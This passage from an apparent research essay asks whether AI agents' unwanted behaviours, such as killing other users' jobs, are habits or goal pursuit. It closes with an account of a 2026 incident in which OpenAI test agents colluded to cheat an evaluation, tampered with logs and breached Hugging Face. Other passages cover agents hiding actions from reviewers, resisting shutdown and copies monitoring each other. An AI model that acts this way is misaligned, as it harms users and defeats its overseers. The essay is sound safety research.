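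On the machine with 200 gigabytes free, starting immediately is worth 1 without any guarantee. The smallest set that satisfies the inequality is therefore empty, so killing the jobs has no intended outcome compared with starting immediately. The same is true in the other two variants, where both options are worth 0.

All of this assumes that researchers know the agent's beliefs and what it values. When they don't, Ward and colleagues use a behavioral version. Let $\Gamma$ be a rule that gives the agent's policy for each version of its environment, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the original environment. The agent behaviorally intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

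$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi|W}}),$$

again with the smallest possible sets. In other words, researchers guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. For the outcome "enough memory", this is almost exactly the free-memory variant. An agent that keeps killing jobs there was not killing them just to free memory.

Ward and colleagues conclude that, by this test, the original CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, since it ran on to the end of the level even with the coin right in front of it, but that the agent trained with more varied coin positions did. They also instructed GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana", and told it that the user would first have to say "monkey". Once the user had said "monkey", GPT-4 stopped trying to get the user to say it and worked on "banana". An instrumental behavior should end this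 way, whereas the job-killing agent repeats a step it no longer needs.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral test and the definition based on beliefs agree if the agent finds the best policy in every version of its environment and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better. An agent with a strong habit doesn't meet the first condition, so we can't infer what it believes or values from its failure to adjust.

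The test can also indicate an intention where there may be none. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped once the user's knowledge was assured. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. They reply that the test requires the researcher's causal model to match the agent's own. A researcher who told the job-killing agent that memory was assured would therefore need to compare the result with the effect of a notice that mentioned memory without assuring it.

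### When the means becomes an end

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that behaviors often outlive their original purposes because people come to want them for their own sake. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a rich banker. It also describes a miser who learned thrift in poverty and keeps saving when he no longer needs to. Allport calls this functional autonomy, meaning that the adult motive grew out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it. The bond that remains is "historical, not functional".

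Some of Allport's evidence fits habit just as well. He cites rats that learned a behavior when hungry and often performed it when full, and others that kept using a long path for a while after learning a short one. In another study, a researcher twice put an irritating substance on rats' ears to make them scratch. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still scratching a great deal. None of this shows that the rats wanted to scratch or to take the long path.

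The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the theory. He argued that if practice turns a means into a motive, the most practiced skills should be the strongest motives, yet people don't usually walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill motivates people while they are still mastering it. A new driver is eager to drive, but once driving is automatic, it becomes a tool for other motives. In Allport's view, lasting interests such as art and science keep their force because nobody ever perfects them.

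Allport's reply makes it less likely that killing jobs has become an end for the job-killing agent. The agent mastered the skill long ago and it worked every time, so by Allport's reasoning it should now be a tool that the agent uses only when something else calls for it. But then the agent should stop when the task is canceled, and it does not. Allport's own rats are also a problem for his reply, since they kept performing a finished skill without the motive it had served. Habit explains both cases more easily.

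Allport distinguishes a motive from a habit by effort. A motive persists despite obstacles, suppresses competing impulses and helps select the situations a person responds to, whereas a habit needs its cue. If killing jobs had become an end, we would expect the agent to work towards it. For example, it might search for other users' jobs when no list is on the screen, or choose a busy computer over an idle one. Searching is weak evidence if the agent listed the running jobs at the start of every training task, because the search could be part of the same habit. A better test would be whether the agent looks for jobs in a way it hadn't used in training.

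### How the answers apply to the job-killing agent

The table applies the five positions to the three variants, on the assumption that the agent's weights are frozen and that the agent kills the jobs even though it can see the relevant fact.

| What makes a behavior instrumental | Memory is already free | The task is canceled | Killing frees no usable memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present belief and desire | No, unless the agent still thinks it needs the memory | No, unless it still wants to finish | No, unless it still thinks that killing helps |
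| Selection at any time in the past | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it fails to do what it is for |
| Recent selection | Yes if "recent" counts training steps; eventually no if it counts time in use | The same | The same |
| Response to changed circumstances | No, since assuring the memory makes no difference | Not as a means to finishing, but perhaps as a means to free memory | No, since what killing achieves makes no difference |
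| Functional autonomy | No, but it may have become an end if the agent works to bring it about | The same | The same |

The canceled task is the least clear case for the counterfactual view, since the agent may still be pursuing free memory because training made it valuable to the agent. To find out, researchers would have to cancel the task and guarantee free memory in the same test.

The historical view and the belief-and-desire view give opposite answers, but they disagree mostly about what the word "instrumental" means. Both sides can agree that killing jobs became common because it freed memory, and that the agent is not now killing jobs in order to free it. If they agree on that, no experiment on the agent could decide between them. Psychologists have terms for both ideas. Heyes and Dickinson call a response "instrumental behaviour" even while asking whether it is intentional, because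 in their field the term covers actions that an animal learns through their consequences.

Biologists have similarly disputed whether a part's function comes from natural selection or from its present role in a larger system. Allen and Bekoff concluded in the 1990s that biology needs both ideas. Both also apply here, since the agent learned to kill jobs as a means to an end but no longer does so as a means to an end.

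A behavior's history is still useful to know, because researchers can rarely read a policy from its weights. If they know that memory was short in every training task, they can work out which cues may trigger the killing and which tasks to add if they retrain the agent. Whether the behavior was recently selected for also matters in practice if training resumes. A behavior that reward still favors is likely to survive further training, while one that nothing favors may gradually disappear as the weights change for other reasons.

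The positions make different predictions about whether killing jobs is a means, an end or a habit. Researchers could distinguish all three by applying the test of Ward and colleagues to two outcomes. They could first assure the agent that it will have enough memory whatever it does. In a separate trial with memory short, they could assure it that the computer is about to end all the other jobs by itself.

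| What drives the killing | Enough memory is assured | The other jobs will end anyway | The job list is hidden and memory is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live aim of freeing memory | Stops killing | Stops killing | Leaves the jobs alone |
| Wanting the other jobs gone | Keeps killing | Stops killing | Looks for the jobs |
| A habit tied to the job list | Keeps killing | Keeps killing | Leaves the jobs alone |

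These predictions assume that the agent believes the assurance and loses nothing by waiting for the computer. They also describe pure cases, and an agent that adjusts to some changes but not others could fall between two rows. An agent could instead resemble Allport's sailor, who would not be content to hear that someone else was at sea. If it had come to value killing the jobs itself, it would keep killing jobs that were about to end anyway, as a habitual agent would. It would differ from the habitual agent only in searching for the jobs when the list is hidden.

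## How much can a habit adapt, and how much harm can it do?

A habit can involve many more steps than a single lever press or kill command. People drive home and cook familiar meals largely out of habit, though both require many steps in the right order. The job-killing agent might list the running jobs, kill them one by one, read the memory meter and start its task, but carrying out such a long sequence skillfully doesn't show that it is pursuing a goal. How it responds when something changes along the way is better evidence of whether it is.

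### Sequences that run as one unit

Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, argue that practice joins separate actions into a single sequence, which a person or animal then chooses as a whole and runs to the end without reconsidering. They cite a monkey that learned to press a series of buttons for a reward. If the reward came partway through, the monkey still pressed the remaining buttons. People make similar slips, such as taking off their socks when they meant to take off only their shoes.

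They looked for such sequences in people using a two-stage game that Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) had introduced in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*. Fifteen people played 270 rounds each. The first choice in a round usually led to one of two slot machines, but about 30% of the time it led to the other. The player then picked one of that machine's two arms. Each arm paid off either 70% or 20% of the time, and these odds changed occasionally. Which arm was better on one machine was unrelated to which was better on the other, so a player needed to see which machine had come up before choosing an arm.

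Players did not always do this. When they made the same first choice again after a win, they also tended to pull the same arm again, even if the other machine had come up. They seem to have been repeating the two choices as a single unit. A general preference for one arm would also have led them to repeat it after a different first choice, and they did not.

This gives a different explanation of why overtrained rats ignore devaluation. In a lever experiment, a rat presses the lever, visits the food tray, eats and returns to the lever hundreds of times in the same order. If the tray visit and the next press become one unit, the food arrives in the middle of it, and a rat that chooses the unit as a whole does not check what the food is now worth. When a rat has two levers, the order varies and the actions stay separate, which would explain why such rats remain goal-directed.

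Dezfouli and colleagues also predicted that the sequences would break up when speed no longer helped. They trained 20 rats until each had earned about 450 helpings of sugar solution, made half of them dislike it, and then let them all press for ten minutes with no reward. In the first five minutes, the two groups pressed about equally. In the last five, the rats that disliked the solution pressed significantly less. The rats therefore looked habitual and then goal-directed within a single test. Watson and colleagues describe the reverse, a difference that fades. The cause is uncertain, because removing the reward also changed the rats' situation, and that alone might have restored goal-directed control.

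*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* treats stored values and action sequences as the two main competing accounts of habit. People seem to use both.

A habit can also respond to what happens at each step. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out that someone can walk home out of habit and still turn left at the correct intersection. Even a small set of stored responses can look flexible. Suppose an agent has a five-step routine, the screen can show any of three things at each step, and the agent has one stored response to each. These 15 responses can produce $3^5 = 243$ different courses of action. If all were equally likely, an engineer who read ten of the logs would probably not see the same one twice, and could easily conclude that the agent was working out what to do at each step.

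A language-model agent that issues one command at a time sees each result before it continues, so it can adapt its routine. If it instead writes ten commands for freeing memory into a script and runs that, the script may continue to the end even after the first command has freed enough.

### What each observation supports

The table lists six things an engineer might see the job-killing agent do, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence of pursuit to the strongest. The last column gives one way habit alone could produce each.

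| Observation | What it supports | How a habit could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| It kills jobs on several similar computers | The behavior is stable | The same cue appears on each computer |
| It repeats the kill command after the computer refuses it | The tendency to act is strong | The cue is still on the screen |
| It ends the same jobs with a different tool | It is trying to end the jobs, at least once it meets the obstacle | Refusals were common in training, and this workaround succeeded |
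| It frees memory by a means it never used in training | It treats free memory as a result to bring about | It learned this response to a refusal from text |
| It stops when enough memory is free, although the jobs are still listed | Its behavior depends on the memory | Training varied the memory, so a high reading became a cue to stop |
| It hides the kills only when someone will review the log | It expects the reviewer to object | Training penalized kills that a reviewer saw, so a mention of review became a cue |

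It is easy to overrate persistence as evidence that a model is pursuing a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell when it reached a certain height. They treated a model's willingness to start again as a sign of goal-directedness. They also counted how many times a model measured a block before estimating its height, but warned that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output. The count therefore can't be used to distinguish deliberate persistence from habit. Rebuilding a tower takes more varied commands, but a model could still repeat its first attempt by copying it from its context.

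A detour is better evidence, but only about what the agent is doing at that point. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks to the usual door of his office building although he knows that door is closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he heads for another door. Habit took him to the closed door, but he was pursuing a goal by the time he changed course. Similarly, the job-killing agent might issue its first kill command out of habit and begin to plan only after the computer rejects the command.

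The absence of a detour is weak evidence of habit, because models often fail to use abilities that they have. Everitt and colleagues measure this by comparing an agent's average result with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If random choice gives 15 centimeters, full use of the agent's abilities would give 19, and the agent manages 17, it scores 0.5. The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, all well behind today's, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The researchers note that developers may also have trained these models to keep answers short and finish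 promptly, so a model that gives up on an obstacle may be serving another goal, or may just not be trying very hard.

Whether an agent stops is informative only if the cue for the habit is still present. Once the agent has killed every job, the job list is empty, so a habit triggered by the list would end too. The engineer therefore has to free the memory while leaving the jobs running, and see whether the agent still kills them. Testing for concealment requires a similar comparison, between tasks with and without a reviewer. An agent that deletes its logs in both cases may have learned to do so as the last step of a routine.

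Novel cases help with all six rows because a stored response is less likely to fit a situation that wasn't in training. The late o3 checkpoint's promise-breaking is strong evidence because it changed with a belief that the model had never practiced acting on. But even an agent that finds an entirely new way to free memory may have no present reason to want the memory.

### When a habit picks the goal

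Habit can determine what an agent tries to achieve, while planning determines how. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) illustrates this with a journalist whose days follow a familiar series of goals, such as finding out what has happened, getting interviews and writing a draft. She doesn't need to work out each morning whether interviews are worthwhile, because they usually have been. But getting an interview with the president takes different steps from getting one with a dissident, so she has to plan how to get each one.

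Kool and colleagues argue that some arrangement like this is hard to avoid. At any moment a person could pursue an enormous number of goals, too many to evaluate by forecasting the consequences of each. A stored record of which goals have been rewarding in similar situations narrows the choice.

Cushman and Morris tested the idea in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015). In a simplified version of their experiment, with invented details, buttons 1 and 2 usually lead to a blue room, and buttons 3 and 4 to a red room. Every button also has a 5% chance of leading to a green room. One player presses button 1 to reach the blue room, but lands in the green room and wins 10 points.

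A planner that expects 10 points in the green room adds $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ to the value of all four buttons, so the win gives it no reason to prefer any of them. A different kind of learner credits whatever it was doing before a win. If it was heading for blue, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the stored value of heading for blue from 0 to 5, while the value of heading for red stays at 0.

The next round offers only buttons 2 and 3, so a habit of pressing button 1 can't affect the choice. If the player now leans toward button 2, the credit must have gone to the goal of reaching the blue room, which buttons 1 and 2 share. Kool and colleagues report that Cushman and Morris found this kind of influence in several versions of the task. This means reward can strengthen the habit of pursuing a goal, even when the person uses a different action to reach it.

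Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) studied a related mixture of planning and habit in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. In a three-stage game, people seemed to plan as far as the second stage and rely on stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for the second stage too.

Habit may also affect which options a person thinks of. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, report eight experiments in which options that had generally been valuable tended to come to mind, even where they were unsuitable. People then chose among them by their value in the situation at hand. An agent that works this way might think of killing jobs in every task, reject the idea in nearly all of them, and do damage only when it failed to evaluate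 the idea properly.

For the job-killing agent, the mixed case would look much like planning with a stored value for free memory left over from training. The list of jobs triggers the subgoal of freeing memory, and the agent plans how to reach it and stops once memory is free. It can vary how it frees memory, but it carries on after the user cancels the task, because the list triggers the subgoal whether or not the task still needs to be finished.

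An agent that valued free memory for its own sake could do all of this too, but it would also have a reason to check for a shortage when no list was on the screen.

### Do language-model agents work this way?

A language-model agent could plausibly end up in the mixed case. Such agents often begin by writing a short plan. If successful attempts in training tended to begin with "First, free some memory", reinforcement would make that line more common, whether or not the present task called for it. The line then becomes part of the context, and the model responds to it much as it would to a user's instruction. Han and colleagues' simulated robot used its learned skills flexibly once it had a goal as input, and here the model would supply that goal itself, out of habit.

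The reasoning that followed could be sound at every step. The agent might note that the computer had rejected its command, list other ways to free memory, compare them and choose the quickest. A person reading the transcript could correctly say that the agent was trying to free memory, but shouldn't conclude that it must still want the task finished or have some larger plan for the memory. The agent can reason well about how to free memory without ever asking whether freeing it is worthwhile.

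There are reasons to doubt that this pattern is common. Written reasoning does not always control the action that follows it. Qwen3-8B showed the reverse pattern when it correctly wrote that the phones belonged in the safe, as the new task required, but then put one in a drawer, as in the old recording. Capable models can also detect when a subgoal has become pointless. GPT-4 stopped trying to get a user to say "monkey" after the user had already said it, and the models that cheated at word games mostly cheated less when the games were easy.

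The late o3 checkpoint is perhaps the closest case, since its deference to the grader was flexible but may have been left over from training. But the grader's approval may have been a goal in itself for o3, and the experiment doesn't distinguish that from a subgoal that the situation triggered.

Researchers could adapt the logic of Cushman and Morris to test whether training strengthens a subgoal, such as freeing memory, as well as the command used to achieve it. They would train one copy of a model on tasks where killing jobs to free memory earns reward, and a second copy on the same tasks with enough memory that it doesn't need to kill any. They would then freeze both copies, remove the kill command and cancel the task. If the first copy frees memory by other means more often than the second, training has strengthened the subgoal too. They would also need to check that the first copy had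 not become more destructive in general, for instance by giving both copies a chance to do damage that frees no memory.

### What power-seeking requires

Many arguments about dangerous AI concern agents that seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what must be true of an AI for this argument to apply. He says an AI "goes rogue" when it tries to gain or keep power in ways its developers did not intend.

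- *Agency.* The AI can search for plans and choose among them, and this process produces the behavior in question. It also sticks to its plans, and its search includes plans for going rogue.
- *Motivation.* The AI cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it.
- *Incentives.* Going rogue looks better to the AI than its best alternative, all things considered.

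The first condition separates the ability to plan from behavior that results from planning. Carlsmith's example is a language model that can write a decent business plan when asked, but need not have chosen its words by predicting their consequences and comparing them with those of other words. People, too, can plan but often act without planning.

A fixed habit of killing jobs does not meet this condition, even if the agent is otherwise capable. The mixed case partly meets it, because the agent plans the steps that free the memory. But the subgoal lasts for only one task, perhaps a few minutes, so the agent has little time to acquire power and none to use it later. A habit of acquiring something more durable, such as passwords or administrator rights, would be more worrying, because the agent might collect them for no present purpose and still have them when it later had a use for them.

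Carlsmith also mentions agents that come to value power for its own sake, because it was once useful and reinforcement turned it into an end. He calls this a real possibility but sets it aside because it needs a different argument. The usual argument is that power would be useful for very many goals. The argument that agents would value power as an end depends on what a particular training process reinforces, so its supporters need evidence about that process.

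None of this makes an agent with habits safe. The conditions apply to individual behaviors, so the same agent could kill jobs out of habit and plan carefully when it moves money. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet several of the conditions at least weakly, including planning-driven behavior and concern for outcomes. He expects developers to build agents that meet them more fully because those agents are more useful.

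The incentive condition also affects how harm can be prevented. Carlsmith describes an employee who thinks she has an even chance of stealing \$10 million from her company and getting away with it, although she would then have to live on the run. The company can influence her by making her job more attractive or by raising the chance that she gets caught. These measures work because she weighs them. A threatened penalty may have no effect on an agent acting from habit, which doesn't weigh penalties, unless the warning itself acts as a cue. But the company can block the action, and a habitual agent won't look for a way around the block.

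### The harm a habit can do

An agent that is pursuing a goal has a reason to protect its ability to pursue it. It may hide what it is doing, resist changes to its weights, or try something more drastic when milder methods fail. A fixed habit doesn't lead to any of this. The job-killing agent has no stake in continuing to kill jobs, so it won't copy itself to another server to avoid scheduled retraining.

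One exception is that the habit itself could resemble self-defense. An agent that was often rewarded in training for restarting stopped programs might restart its own process after an operator shuts it down. It could do this without any wish to survive, but the operator would have as much trouble turning it off as if it wanted to survive.

A single habitual act can destroy something permanently, even without escalation. Research data deleted out of habit is as hard to recover as data deleted for some gain. The risk is greater when an agent runs a whole script at once, because it may pass the point where someone could have stopped it. Requiring approval before the destructive step is more useful than requiring it before the first step, which may look harmless.

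The harm also depends on how many copies of the agent are running. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, each on 20 tasks a day, and the agent needlessly kills other users' jobs in one task out of every thousand. That makes 200 incidents a day, and if each destroys five hours of work, users lose 1,000 hours a day. A tester who watched 100 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no incidents.

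Copies also tend to fail together, since, as Carlsmith points out, copies of the same weights are highly correlated in whether they are aligned. Suppose any given model has a 5% chance of having learned to treat killing jobs as routine. If a company has one model check another's commands, and the two learned independently, the chance that both have the fault is 0.25%. If the checker is a copy of the agent, the chance is 5%. The copy might still object, because reviewing a command is a different situation from being about to issue one and may not trigger the habit, but it would be unwise to count on that.

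Which kind of agent is more dangerous therefore depends on the setting. A habit does damage in proportion to how often its cue appears, and engineers can usually end it by removing the cue or the command. Live pursuit of a goal can produce new kinds of damage that nobody has blocked. The mixed case has some of both problems because the subgoal appears wherever the cue does, and the agent tries another method when one is blocked.

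### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

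According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13 to help each other cheat on an evaluation. They found a general way to cheat within hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was an offshoot of this effort. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the motive was to understand how the scoring program worked.

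Several observations in the earlier table suggest that the agents were actively pursuing a goal. They kept working for days, divided the work, developed new approaches when old ones failed and tried to tamper with logs. A fixed sequence of actions could not plausibly do all this. A reader's comment on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, offers the simple explanation that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

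That explains the agents' methods better than their interest in the scorer. Learning how a test is scored probably helped in many training tasks, so reinforcement could have made it a subgoal that agents adopt whenever they notice a scorer and then pursue through flexible planning. Both explanations predict persistent, inventive behavior. The subgoal was also still useful here, because the agents needed the scorer to accept their cheats. The breach is therefore not a clear example of a behavior that outlasted its purpose, even if training had made the agents more inclined to investigate scorers than the task required.

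The differences between agents don't establish how rigid the habit was. Roughly 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, and a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes a passage from the report about one that refused to take part and called another agent's activity malicious. A very rigid habit should have produced more uniform behavior, but the agents had read different messages and done different work by then, and a frozen policy can act differently in different contexts. The transcripts are also imperfect evidence, since noze reports that 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed.

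Rerunning the agents in a sealed simulation would give better evidence. Researchers could tell some agents exactly how the scorer works, so that they have no reason to find out. They could tell others that nobody will record a score, but leave the scorer in place. Agents that investigate the scorer only to get a high score should stop in both cases, if they believe what they are told. Agents with a trained subgoal of understanding scorers should stop in the first case but continue in the second. If the agents continued in both cases, a more rigid habit or an interest in scorers for their own sake would be a more likely explanation.

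Outsiders can't run this experiment without access to the models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Investigators could then check whether investigating a scorer had often earned reward in training, and whether the models still do it when there is nothing to gain.
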